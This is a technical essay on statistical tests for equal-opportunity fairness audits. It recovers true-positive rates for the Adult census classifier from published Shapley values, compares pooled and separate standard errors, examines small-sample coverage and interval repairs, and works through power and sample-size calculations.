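The data are Kohavi's *Census Income* (1996), which other audits call Adult. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from the 1994 Census database, keeping people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week, according to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*. It has 48,842 records, about two thirds of them men, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record has a survey weight, the number of people it represents in the population. The test counts every record once, so its results describe the classifier's performance on these records and not on the American population.

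Amri-Jouidel and colleagues trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. Their classifier averages the predicted probabilities of five models: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. Its four features are age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. During training they gave more weight to the high earners, the smaller class, so that both classes counted equally.

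The test set contains 2,862 men and 501 women who earn more than $50,000. The z-test uses only these actual positives, so women make up 15% of its sample, compared with a third of the dataset.

### From Shapley values to true-positive rates

The paper reports a difference of 0.482 between the Shapley values of men and women, not between their TPRs. A team member's Shapley value is the amount by which the team's result improves when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. Here the members are the two groups, and a team's result is the classifier's TPR on the people in it, divided by 0.5, the TPR of a coin flip. An empty team scores zero.

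If men join first, they add $2p_1$, twice their own TPR. If they join second, they add $2p - 2p_2$, the score for everyone less the score for women alone, where $p$ is the TPR for both groups together. The men's Shapley value is the average of the two, and the women's follows in the same way:

$$\varphi_1 = p + (p_1 - p_2), \qquad \varphi_2 = p - (p_1 - p_2).$$

The difference is therefore $2(p_1-p_2)$, and the factor of two cancels in the z-statistic.

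These formulas also make it possible to recover the TPRs, which the paper does not report directly. The published Shapley values are 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. Half their sum gives a pooled TPR of 0.806, and half their difference gives a gap of 0.241. Given the group sizes, the TPRs must be about 0.84 for men and 0.60 for women. Only one set of whole-number counts reproduces both Shapley values and their difference to three decimals:

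| Recovered from the published figures | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives (published) | 2,862 | 501 | 3,363 |
| True positives | 2,409 | 301 | 2,710 |
| False negatives | 453 | 200 | 653 |
| TPR | 0.842 | 0.601 | 0.806 |

The paper considers four other rules for dividing the result. With two groups, three of them give the same values as Shapley's. The fourth, the Solidarity value, gives 0.926 for men and 0.685 for women, which differ by the TPR gap, 0.241. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues generally prefer testing several rules for robustness, but their theorem implies that every rule gives the same $Z$ for the gap between two groups.

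In the paper, men account for 65% of the classifier's improvement over a coin flip under the Shapley value and 57% under the Solidarity value, although the predictions are the same. The two TPRs are easier to interpret. If the classifier recognised high-earning women at the men's rate, it would find about 422 of the 501 instead of 301.

### The test with each standard error

The following figures are recomputed from the recovered counts. The pooled standard error is

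$$SE_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{0.806 \times 0.194 \times \left(\frac{1}{2862}+\frac{1}{501}\right)} = 0.0192,$$

and the z-statistic is $0.241/0.0192 = 12.6$. The separate standard error is

$$SE_{\text{sep}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.842\times 0.158}{2862}+\frac{0.601\times 0.399}{501}} = 0.0229,$$

which gives a $Z$ of 10.5. Both values are far beyond 1.96, so the auditor rejects equal opportunity either way, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues did.

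The choice of standard error changes the confidence interval. For the difference in Shapley values, the paper gives a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.557. Doubling the pooled standard error and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.075 around the difference of 0.482, which reproduces the published interval. The same calculation with the separate standard error gives a margin of 0.090 and an interval from 0.392 to 0.572. For the gap in TPRs, the pooled interval runs from 0.203 to 0.278 and the separate one from 0.196 to 0.286.

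The separate interval is the right one because the pooled standard error assumes that men and women have the same TPR, and the test decisively rejected that assumption. If the true TPRs are close to the recovered ones, an interval built with the pooled standard error would contain the true gap in about 90% of samples instead of 95%.

The choice of standard error can change the verdict when some gap between the groups is tolerated, though it would not change anyone's view of the classifier. With the separate standard error, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level supports a violation at any tolerance below 0.203. With the pooled standard error, the limit appears to be 0.209.

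A footnote in the paper relies on the same assumption. It gives the variance of the women's estimated TPR as 5.7 times the men's, which is the ratio of the group sizes (2,862 men to 501 women) and would be correct if the two TPRs were equal. With the recovered TPRs, the variance ratio is about 10.3, and the women's estimate accounts for 91% of the variance of the gap.

### When pooling understates the error

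A little algebra shows where the two formulas part. The pooled variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is a weighted average of the two groups' own variances, plus a term for the gap between them. Multiplying it by $1/n_1^+ + 1/n_2^+$ gives

$$SE_{\text{pool}}^2 = \frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_2^+} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_1^+} + \frac{(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)^2}{n_1^+ + n_2^+}.$$

The first two terms match those in the separate formula, but with the group sizes swapped. In the census example, the pooled formula divides the women's variance of 0.240 by the number of men, and the men's variance of 0.133 by the number of women. This makes the standard error too small, because the larger variance belongs to the smaller group. The last term increases the standard error, but here it is only about a tenth as large as the error from the swap.

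Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, gives the difference between the two squared standard errors in a large-sample form:

$$SE_{\text{pool}}^2 - SE_{\text{sep}}^2 \approx \left(\frac{1}{n_2^+}-\frac{1}{n_1^+}\right)\big[p_1(1-p_1)-p_2(1-p_2)\big] + \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{n_1^++n_2^+}.$$

He writes about randomised experiments, where treatment and control take the place of the two groups, but the formulas are the same. The table shows both standard errors for the census TPRs at different group sizes. Only the first row describes real data, and all the standard errors were recomputed.

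| Actual positives, men and women | TPRs, men and women | Pooled error | Separate error | Pooled $Z$ | Separate $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,862 and 501 | 0.842, 0.601 | 0.0192 | 0.0229 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| 2,862 and 501 | 0.601, 0.842 | 0.0233 | 0.0187 | −10.3 | −12.9 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.842, 0.601 | 0.0201 | 0.0193 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

In the second row the TPRs are swapped, so the smaller group now has the smaller variance and pooling overstates the standard error. In the third row the groups are equal in size, so it doesn't matter which group has which TPR, and only the gap term remains. Pooling then slightly overstates the standard error whenever the observed TPRs differ.

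The first row is probably the most common pattern in audits. Because $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half, the group with the lower TPR has the larger variance when both TPRs are above one half. If that group is also the smaller one, as when a classifier has a lower TPR for a minority group, the pooled formula tends to understate the standard error.

### Why both tests are still valid

If equal opportunity holds, both terms in Ding's formula vanish, so both tests have a false-alarm rate close to α in large samples. *Learn-As-you-GO (LAGO) Trials* (2025), a paper on clinical trial design, points out that the pooled variance estimate is biased when the true proportions differ. This bias doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, which applies only when they are equal, but it does affect the test's power and any interval built from the same standard error.

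The two tests rarely give different results in a large sample, because a gap that is only just significant is small, and the standard errors are nearly equal when the gap is small. With the census group sizes and a pooled TPR of 0.806, the pooled test rejects equality once the men's TPR exceeds the women's by about 0.0375, and the separate test once the gap reaches about 0.0394. The tests disagree only if the gap falls between those two values.

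Statisticians have argued over which test is better since at least 1977, when Herbert Robbins posed it as a fundamental question of practical statistics. Eberhardt and Fligner (1977), in *A Comparison of Two Tests for Equality of Two Proportions*, compared the two tests' large-sample efficiency and favoured the separate statistic in some cases, including equal group sizes. Cressie (1978), in *Testing for the equality of two binomial proportions*, offered another large-sample answer. Ding also finds the separate test more powerful when the groups are the same size. When they differ in size, which test is more powerful depends on the two rates and the ratio of the sizes.

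When the groups are the same size, the separate standard error is never larger than the pooled one, so the separate test rejects every table that the pooled test rejects, and sometimes a few more. Some of those extra rejections happen when equal opportunity holds, so part of the extra power comes from a higher false-alarm rate. This difference in false-alarm rates disappears as the sample grows.

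Evidence from exact tests favours the pooled statistic. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) identifies the separate z-test as the Wald test, which estimates the standard error from the observed rates, and the pooled z-test as the score test, which estimates it under the null hypothesis. The paper built exact versions of both, and the separate version performed substantially worse. For the ordinary large-sample versions in larger trials, it concludes that the best choice depends on how far above its nominal level one will let the false-alarm rate rise.

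Penn State's online statistics course teaches the pooled test, but notes that some statisticians use the separate standard error because the test then rejects exactly when the confidence interval excludes zero. This helps an auditor who publishes both the test and the interval, since few readers will understand why a significant gap comes with an interval that contains zero.

A sensible default is to use the pooled error when testing whether the gap is zero and the separate error for everything else, including intervals and tests with a tolerance. An auditor who wants the test and interval to agree can use the separate error for both. Alternatively, she can build the interval by testing each possible gap with the two TPRs constrained to differ by that amount, which is the same as the pooled test when the gap is zero. She should state her choice in the audit plan.

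### The same test as a chi-square

Many statistical packages offer Pearson's chi-square test for a table of counts instead of a two-proportion z-test. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the chi-square statistic is the square of the pooled $Z$, and the p-values are identical. The University of Texas *Supplement to Chapter 26* works through the algebra cell by cell.

Pearson's test compares each count with the count expected if both groups had the pooled TPR. At that rate the classifier would miss 97.3 of the 501 women, but it missed 200, an excess of 102.7. Since the row and column totals are fixed, the other three counts must differ from their expected values by the same amount, up or down. In general this amount is

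$$D = \frac{n_1^+ n_2^+}{n_1^+ + n_2^+}\,|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2|.$$

The statistic adds up $D^2$ divided by each expected count $E$. The reciprocals of the four expected counts sum to $(1/n_1^+ + 1/n_2^+)/[\hat p(1-\hat p)]$, so

$$\chi^2 = D^2\sum\frac{1}{E} = \frac{(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1^+}+\frac{1}{n_2^+}\right)} = Z^2.$$

For the recovered census counts, $\chi^2$ is 158.2, the square of 12.58. The critical value at the 0.05 level is 3.84, the square of 1.96. The 200 missed women contribute 108.5 of the total because their cell has the smallest expected count of the four.

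Squaring $Z$ removes its sign, so the chi-square test cannot show which group has the lower true-positive rate. An auditor who planned a one-sided test therefore needs $Z$. Some packages apply a continuity correction to two-by-two tables by default, which makes the statistic slightly smaller than $Z^2$.

The chi-square form is easier to extend. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin sort borrowers into classes, compare observed with expected counts in each class, and add up the results. If borrowers aren't sorted into classes, this is the ordinary chi-square test of equal selection rates. If the only class is the actual positives, the test gives the squared z-statistic for equal opportunity.

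### After the predictions are corrected

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then corrected the classifier with a post-processing method from Hardt and colleagues, which changes some predictions to achieve equalized odds. They repeated the test to check that it no longer rejected the null hypothesis. The difference in Shapley values fell from 0.482 to 0.047, with a published 95% interval of −0.028 to 0.122.

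This interval has the same margin as the first one, 0.075, although the correction changed the pooled TPR from 0.806 to 0.683. A rate closer to one half has a larger variance, so the margin should have grown to 0.088, given the same numbers of actual positives. Reusing the standard error from before the correction would give the published margin.

| | TPRs, men and women (recovered) | Difference in Shapley values | Published interval | Recomputed, pooled | Recomputed, separate |
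|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.482 | 0.407 to 0.557 | 0.407 to 0.557 | 0.392 to 0.572 |
| After correction | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.047 | −0.028 to 0.122 | −0.041 to 0.135 | −0.043 to 0.137 |

All three intervals after the correction contain zero, so the conclusion is the same. The recomputed $Z$ is 1.04, with a p-value of 0.30. The choice of standard error hardly matters now that the two TPRs are close.

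Amri-Jouidel and colleagues present this result as a check that their method "recognizes the absence of unfairness", but that claim is too strong. The gap in TPRs is now 0.0235, with a 90% interval from about −0.014 to 0.061, so an equivalence test with a tolerance of five percentage points would be inconclusive. The result is also valid only if they did not tune the correction on the test records.

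The recovered TPRs also show that the gap closed mostly because the men's TPR fell by almost sixteen points, while the women's rose by about six. The corrected classifier recognises about 30 more high-earning women and about 450 fewer high-earning men. A test of the gap cannot distinguish this from a correction that raised the women's TPR to the men's level, so an auditor should report both TPRs alongside the test result.

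### The bootstrap comparison

The paper's bootstrap comparison applies only to its test of feature contributions. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divide the difference of 0.482 among the four features by applying the Shapley value again, with the features as the team members. Age contributes 0.430, weekly hours 0.281 and education 0.067, while marital status contributes −0.296, so it narrows the gap. Every contribution except education's is significant.

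They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the test set, resampling separately within each combination of gender and true label. They describe the two sets of intervals as closely aligned except for education under two of the rules, and they attribute that discrepancy to the small number of women among the actual positives.

The intervals agree less well than this suggests. Under one of the five rules, the least squares prenucleolus, the formula's interval for age runs from 0.340 to 0.479, while the bootstrap's runs from 0.379 to 0.439 and is less than half as wide. For education, the formula's interval contains zero (−0.025 to 0.178) and the bootstrap's does not (0.020 to 0.133). The shortage of women probably does not explain these differences, since it affects both methods. The two methods agree on the three largest contributions, but the comparison does not establish whether the formula's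 intervals for features are the right width.

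## When the normal approximation can be trusted

Both versions of the z-statistic approach a normal distribution as the sample size grows, and the census groups were large enough for the normal approximation to work well. The approximation can fail badly if a group is small or its TPR is close to 1, and it fails differently for the two standard errors.

### Ten people against a thousand

Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 0.90 in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Group 1 has 1,000 actual positives, of whom the classifier finds exactly 900. Group 2 has only 10. The number found in group 2 is binomial, which makes it possible to list every outcome with its probability and the resulting $Z$ (group 1 minus group 2):

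| Found in group 2 | Probability | $Z$, separate | $Z$, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | −10.54 | −1.05 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 1.38 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 1.1% | 1.93 | 3.11 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | 2.53 or more | 4.12 or more |

With the separate standard error, the auditor rejects equal opportunity whenever the classifier finds all ten people in group 2, because that group's estimated variance is then zero, as it was for the two girls in the Adult data. This happens in more than a third of samples and raises her false-alarm rate to 35% instead of 5%. Each time, she concludes that the classifier favours group 2, yet she does not reject when it finds only six of the ten.

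The pooled test does much better. It rejects when the classifier finds seven or fewer positives in group 2, which happens with probability 7.0%. In a real audit, group 1's observed rate would vary too. Finding seven in group 2 would then lead to rejection only if the classifier found at least 894 in group 1, and the false-alarm rate would be about 5.6%.

That is close to 5%, but nearly all the errors are in one direction. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level should wrongly find group 2 worse off 2.5% of the time and better off equally often. Here it finds group 2 worse off more than twice as often as it should. It almost never finds group 2 better off, because even a perfect result for group 2 gives a $Z$ of only −1.05.

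### Where the error comes from

With ten actual positives, the estimated TPR can take only eleven values, spaced 0.1 apart. If the true TPR is 0.9, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.095, so reclassifying one person changes the estimate by more than one standard deviation. No cut-off gives the auditor a false-rejection probability of 2.5%, because rejecting at seven or fewer true positives gives 7.0% and rejecting at six or fewer gives 1.3%.

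The distribution is also lopsided. The skewness of a binomial count, which is zero for any symmetric distribution, is

$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

When the TPR is 0.90, the skewness of its estimate is −0.84 for ten people, so the distribution has a long tail towards low TPRs. For 1,000 people, the skewness is −0.08.

The test uses the gap, though, and the skewness of one group offsets that of the other. If both groups have TPR $p$, the skewness of the gap is

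$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot\frac{1/n_1^+ - 1/n_2^+}{\sqrt{1/n_1^+ + 1/n_2^+}}.$$

The gap's skewness is zero when the groups have the same number of actual positives, however high the TPR. It is 0.07 for the bank's groups of 100 and 50, and 0.83 for the groups of 1,000 and 10. A large comparison group makes the gap more skewed because it has almost no skewness to offset the small group's.

Zhou, Tsao and Qin (2003), in *New Intervals for the Difference Between Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, separate the two kinds of error with an Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the normal approximation. One term corrects for skewness and the other for the fact that counts of people are whole numbers. Both shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The printed skewness term needs correcting before use, because it is not zero when the two groups have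 equal sizes and equal TPRs, even though the distribution of the TPR gap is then symmetric.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that rounding is a larger problem than skewness for two-sided intervals, because skewness adds errors on one side and removes them on the other. One-sided intervals have no such offset, so skewness can be the larger problem when an auditor tests only whether a small group has a lower true-positive rate.

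The central limit theorem shows that these errors disappear eventually, but it puts no limit on them at any particular sample size. The Berry–Esseen theorem does. For a single TPR, divided by its true standard error, the probability of falling below any given value differs from the normal probability by at most

$$C\,\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $C$ is a constant below 0.48. With ten people and a TPR of 0.90, the bound is about 0.41, while the largest actual difference is 0.24. With 1,000 people the bound is 0.04, still larger than the 0.025 in each tail that the auditor cares about. To guarantee an error below half a percentage point, she would need about 69,000 actual positives. The theorem is thus too cautious to set a sample size. But it does show that accuracy depends on $n\,p(1-p)$ and not on $n$ alone.

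### Count the misses, not the positives

When the TPR is high, $n\,p(1-p)$ is roughly the expected number of false negatives, or misses. With 200 actual positives and a TPR of 0.99, the classifier should miss only two people on average. In 13% of samples it would miss nobody, and the separate formula would again give the group a variance of zero. Comparing that group with a group of 1,000 whose observed TPR is 0.99 would then give $Z$ = −3.2. The normal approximation is about as poor for 200 people at a TPR of 0.99 as for 20 people at 0.90, where the expected number of misses is also two and the chance of none is 12%.

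Most rules of thumb therefore set a minimum for the cells of the table. Brown and colleagues surveyed 11 popular textbooks and found that the usual advice was to require at least 5 or 10 expected successes and failures. They call another rule, requiring a sample of 50 unless the proportion is very small, "patently misleading". Ferrara and colleagues require 30 in every cell, but in his 2026 work Ferrara switches from normal to Bayesian intervals only when a count is below 10.

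The following table covers the hardest case, where the TPR is close to 1 and the comparison group is so large that its TPR is effectively known. The number of misses in the small group then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For each minimum number of expected misses, the last two columns each give the worst false-alarm rate on one side when the expected number is at or above that minimum. Both rates should be 2.5%.

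| Expected misses in the small group | Chance of no misses | Skewness | Pooled test wrongly finds the group worse off | Separate test wrongly finds the group better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | −1.00 | 8.4% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.7% | −0.45 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | −0.32 | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| 30 | practically none | −0.18 | 3.6% | 5.4% |

A minimum count of 5 mainly prevents the variance from collapsing. Raising it to 10 or 30 also reduces the skewness, but slowly, because skewness falls only with the square root of the count. The right minimum also depends on which standard error the test uses. The pooled test with 5 expected misses does slightly better than the separate test with 30. A threshold of 30 therefore makes more sense for Ferrara and colleagues, who use the separate formula, than for an auditor who pools.

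It also matters whether a rule uses expected or observed counts. Brown and colleagues object that a rule based on observed counts cannot guarantee an interval's coverage, the share of all possible samples in which it contains the true value. For the 200 people with a TPR of 0.99, the classifier misses five or more in only about 5% of samples, and in those samples the estimated TPR is too low. A rule requiring five observed misses would therefore let the auditor use the normal approximation only when her estimate was unusually low.

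### How often intervals contain the true value

The separate interval for one group's TPR, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, should contain the true TPR 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues computed its actual coverage from exact binomial probabilities. With 100 actual positives, coverage is 95.2% at a TPR of 0.894 but 91.1% at 0.893. At a TPR of 0.5, where the binomial distribution has no skew, coverage is 95.1% with 17 actual positives but 91.9% with 40, even though the 20 expected hits and 20 expected misses in the larger sample satisfy the textbook rules.

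The paper's most extreme example has a true TPR of 0.995. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 people and drops to 79.2% at 592, because an interval based on exactly one miss just includes the true TPR at 591 people and just excludes it at 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one miss, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points.

A larger sample does not necessarily improve the approximation if its TPR is closer to 1. Brown and colleagues show that even as the sample grows without limit, the worst coverage is only 87.0% with at least 5 expected hits and 5 expected misses, and 90.5% with at least 10 of each. *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000) cites related calculations of the sample size beyond which coverage stays at 94% or more. That size is 646 people at a TPR of 0.90 and 7,963 at 0.99, or about 65 and 80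 expected misses, well above what any of the usual rules require.

Average coverage is better than in these worst cases. When Bowyer and colleagues averaged over accuracies between 0 and 1, normal 95% intervals from 100 questions had 92.5% coverage. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies a related measure, comparing how well two clinical models rank patients rather than their TPRs. It reports that coverage rose from 91.4% in subgroups of 10 patients to 95.6% in subgroups of 200.

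Agresti and Caffo averaged the coverage of intervals for the gap between two proportions over all pairs of true rates, weighting every pair equally. The table compares the separate interval with their adjusted interval and one that Robert Newcombe proposed in 1998.

| People in each group | Average coverage: separate | Adjusted | Newcombe | Pairs with coverage below 93%: separate | Adjusted | Newcombe |
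|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 89.1% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 88% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 20 and 20 | 92.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 40% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 30 and 30 | 93.3% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 18% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 30 and 10 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 93% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Adding 20 people to one of two groups of 10 barely changes the separate interval's average coverage but increases the share of pairs with poor coverage. The smaller group still determines how well the interval works.

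Equal weighting makes these averages less relevant to audits, where the TPRs are often high and close together. In small samples, the adjusted interval is much wider than necessary when the two rates average more than about 0.8. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that none of the approximate intervals performs particularly well in small groups when both proportions are near 0 or 1. They consider the adjusted interval acceptable there from 30 people per group and Newcombe's from 40. They report that the separate interval's coverage does not generally reach about 95% until each group has 100 people. But this minimum is again a count of people rather than misses, and 100 people at a TPR of 0.99 give one expected miss.

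### Repairing the interval

Agresti and Caffo's adjustment is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each group and then use the separate formula:

$$\tilde p_g = \frac{TP_g+1}{n_g^++2}, \qquad \tilde p_1-\tilde p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1^++2}+\frac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2^++2}}.$$

The added miss keeps the variance above zero, and both additions pull each TPR slightly towards one half, as a flat Bayesian prior would.

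In the worked case where the classifier finds all ten people in group 2, the adjusted TPRs are 901/1,002 and 11/12, or 0.899 and 0.917. The unadjusted interval for the gap runs from −0.119 to −0.081 and excludes the true gap of zero, while the adjusted interval runs from −0.175 to 0.140 and includes it. With 900 people still found in group 1, the adjusted interval excludes zero only if the classifier finds six or fewer in group 2, so its coverage is 98.7%, compared with 65% for the unadjusted interval. For the bank, the adjustment moves each limit by at most 0.003.

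Newcombe's interval starts from a Wilson interval for each group. This contains every value of the TPR that a z-test would not reject when it uses the standard error implied by that value instead of the estimated one. Its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p_g + \dfrac{z^2}{2n_g^+} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g^+}+\dfrac{z^2}{4(n_g^+)^2}}}{1+z^2/n_g^+}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If the classifier finds ten out of ten positives, the 95% Wilson interval for its true-positive rate runs from 0.72 to 1. Brown and colleagues recommend this interval for single proportions in small samples. When at least 5 hits and 5 misses are expected, its worst coverage in the limit is 93.6%, compared with 87.0% for the standard interval.

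Calling each group's limits $l_g$ and $u_g$, Newcombe combines them into an interval for the gap from

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

With all ten found, Newcombe's interval is −0.120 to 0.178, which contains zero. With seven found, it is 0.007 to 0.504, which just excludes zero, and the pooled test also rejects equality. Newcombe's interval prevents the collapse but still leads us to conclude too often that the classifier treats group 2 worse, and its coverage in this case is 93.0%. The adjusted interval is more cautious. In Agresti and Caffo's 10,000 random cases with 10 to 30 people per group, its lowest coverage was 92%, compared with 86% for Newcombe's interval.

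The choice of method hardly matters in larger groups. Zhou and colleagues compare the sensitivity of magnetic resonance imaging for advanced prostate cancer at two hospitals. Sensitivity is the same as the TPR, so the calculation is the same as in an equal-opportunity audit. The 95% interval for the gap is −0.364 to 0.076 with the separate formula, −0.353 to 0.077 with the adjustment and −0.347 to 0.074 with Newcombe's method.

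### The continuity correction

The continuity correction, an older repair, deals only with rounding. It reduces the size of the observed gap by half a person in each group, $\frac12(1/n_1^+ + 1/n_2^+)$, before the auditor divides by the standard error. In the worked case, the correction is 0.0505. With seven people found in group 2, the pooled $Z$ falls from 2.08 to 1.55, and the test no longer rejects. It rejects only at six or fewer, which has a probability of 1.3%. Fisher's exact test also does not reject at seven, with a p-value of about 0.07.

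The correction does not help the separate test, because adjusting by half a person does not make up for the missing variance. When all ten people are found, $Z$ changes from −10.5 to −5.2, so the false-alarm rate stays at 35%.

The correction usually makes confidence intervals too wide. Reed (2009), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Proportions*, found that for two groups of 20 it raised coverage above 95% but widened the intervals. Fagerland and colleagues dismiss the corrected interval as too conservative even in large samples. Agresti and Caffo add that its coverage can still fall well below 95% when both rates are near 0 or 1. Two better intervals are available, so there seems little reason to use the corrected one.

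### Choosing a method from the counts

An auditor can choose the test based on the smallest expected count under equal opportunity. For each of the two groups, she multiplies the number of actual positives by the pooled TPR to get the expected true positives, and by one minus the pooled TPR to get the expected false negatives. She then uses the smallest of these four counts.

| Smallest expected count | Test of equal TPRs |
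|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pooled z-test |
| 5 to 10 | Pooled z-test, with an exact test as a check if the p-value is near α or one group is much larger |
| Below 5 | Exact test |

The bank's smallest expected count is 12 misses in group 2, so the pooled z-test is adequate. In the example with groups of 1,000 and 10, the smallest expected count is about 1, so the analyst should use an exact test.

For the interval, she can skip the rules and use the adjusted method or Newcombe's at every sample size. The software guide *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* marks the plain separate interval as not recommended and lists packages that compute better ones. The adjustment also suits the 90% interval used in tests with a tolerance, because that interval's coverage can also fall far below its stated level. For groups of 10 to 30, Agresti and Caffo found that the 90% interval's coverage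 was below 88% in 62% of cases without the adjustment and in 1.6% with it.

Agresti and Caffo would keep Pearson's chi-square test, whose statistic is the square of the pooled z-statistic, because a test based on their adjusted interval rejects too rarely when the shared rate is near 0 or 1. The two tests usually give the same result. With 30 people per group and a shared TPR of 0.90, they agree in 97% of samples.

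Current audits sometimes use a better method for the interval than for the test. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for the sensitivity of each patient subgroup, but compares each subgroup with all other patients by a z-test. For a small subgroup, this is like comparing ten people with a thousand. The study also requires stricter p-values because it makes many comparisons, and these depend on the far tails, where the normal approximation is least reliable. If an auditor made twenty comparisons and tested each at a level of 0.0025, the pooled test in the worked case would reject at six or fewer true positives. The probability of that is 1.3%, about five times the intended rate.

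The cut-offs of 5 and 10 in the table are conventions. Mathematicians have proved that the normal approximation becomes exact as group sizes grow without limit, and that a minimum group size alone cannot guarantee good coverage when the TPR may be close to 1. The error rates are calculated for particular group sizes and TPRs, and the only approximation in them is the Poisson model in the table of misses. The auditor decides how far above 5% a false-alarm rate may rise. *Confidence intervals for Proportions* describes the same disagreement among statisticians about intervals, where some want at least 95% coverage whatever the true proportion and others want 95% on average. Instead of using a general rule, she can have a computer work out the z-test's exact false-alarm rate for her own group sizes at each plausible common TPR.

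## How many actual positives a test needs

An auditor can have enough actual positives for an accurate z-test but far too few to reliably detect a gap. Suppose two groups have 50 actual positives each, and their true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70. The smallest expected count is 12.5 misses, enough to keep the test's false-alarm rate near 5%. But the test would detect this ten-point gap only about 21% of the time. Rules about cell counts limit false alarms but don't ensure that the test can detect a gap, so the auditor also needs a power calculation, preferably before she collects any data.

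### From a gap to a sample size

If equal opportunity holds, $Z$ is centred on zero. A real gap shifts the whole distribution sideways by the size of the gap in standard errors:

$$Z \approx \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{SE},\ 1\right), \qquad SE^2 = \sum_{g=1}^{2} \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g^+}.$$

The auditor rejects when $Z$ passes 1.96, so the power is the share of the shifted distribution beyond that point. (A little also lies beyond −1.96, but it is negligible for any gap worth planning for.) To reach 80% power, the centre must lie 0.84 above the cut-off, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In general, if β is the accepted probability of missing the gap,

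$$\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{SE} = z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}.$$

With $n^+$ actual positives in each group, solving for $n^+$ gives

$$n^+ = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the first factor is 7.85. Detecting a difference between TPRs of 0.79 and 0.68 then requires 7.85 × 0.3835 / 0.0121, or 249 actual positives per group. For TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75, the requirement is 1,091 per group. These figures use the separate standard error, and the pooled test requires 252 and 1,094, so the choice makes almost no difference when both groups have the same number of actual positives.

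| Higher TPR | Positives per group for a gap of 0.10 | For a gap of 0.05 | For a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 138 | 432 | 2,210 |
| 0.80 | 291 | 1,091 | 6,507 |
| 0.60 | 385 | 1,531 | 9,490 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the requirement, since the gap enters the formula squared. High TPRs need fewer people because their estimates vary less.

All of these are counts of actual positives, and the auditor usually has to label many other people to find them. If one person in ten is positive, 1,091 positives means about 10,900 labelled people in each group. If only 7% turn out to be positive, those 10,900 people include about 760 positives, and the power falls from 80% to 65%. She can avoid this by labelling people until she reaches the planned number of positives in each group. This doesn't bias the TPRs as long as she bases the decision to stop only on the labels, not the predictions.

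### The smallest detectable gap

Often the data already exist and the auditor can't collect more. She can then turn the formula round and ask which gaps her sample would reveal:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = (z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\times SE.$$

The standard error depends on the TPRs, so the analyst has to assume a value for at least one of them. If group 1 at the bank has a TPR of 0.80, a test with 100 actual positives in group 1 and 50 in group 2 has 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.23, which would put group 2's TPR at 0.57. The census test set has 2,862 men and 501 women who are actual positives, enough to detect a gap of about 0.05.

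The bank's 0.23 is much larger than the observed gap of 0.145 at which its test rejects. If the true gap were 0.145, the observed gap would fall below that threshold in about half of all samples, so the power would be about 50%. An auditor who treats the rejection threshold as the smallest gap the test can reliably detect will overestimate its power.

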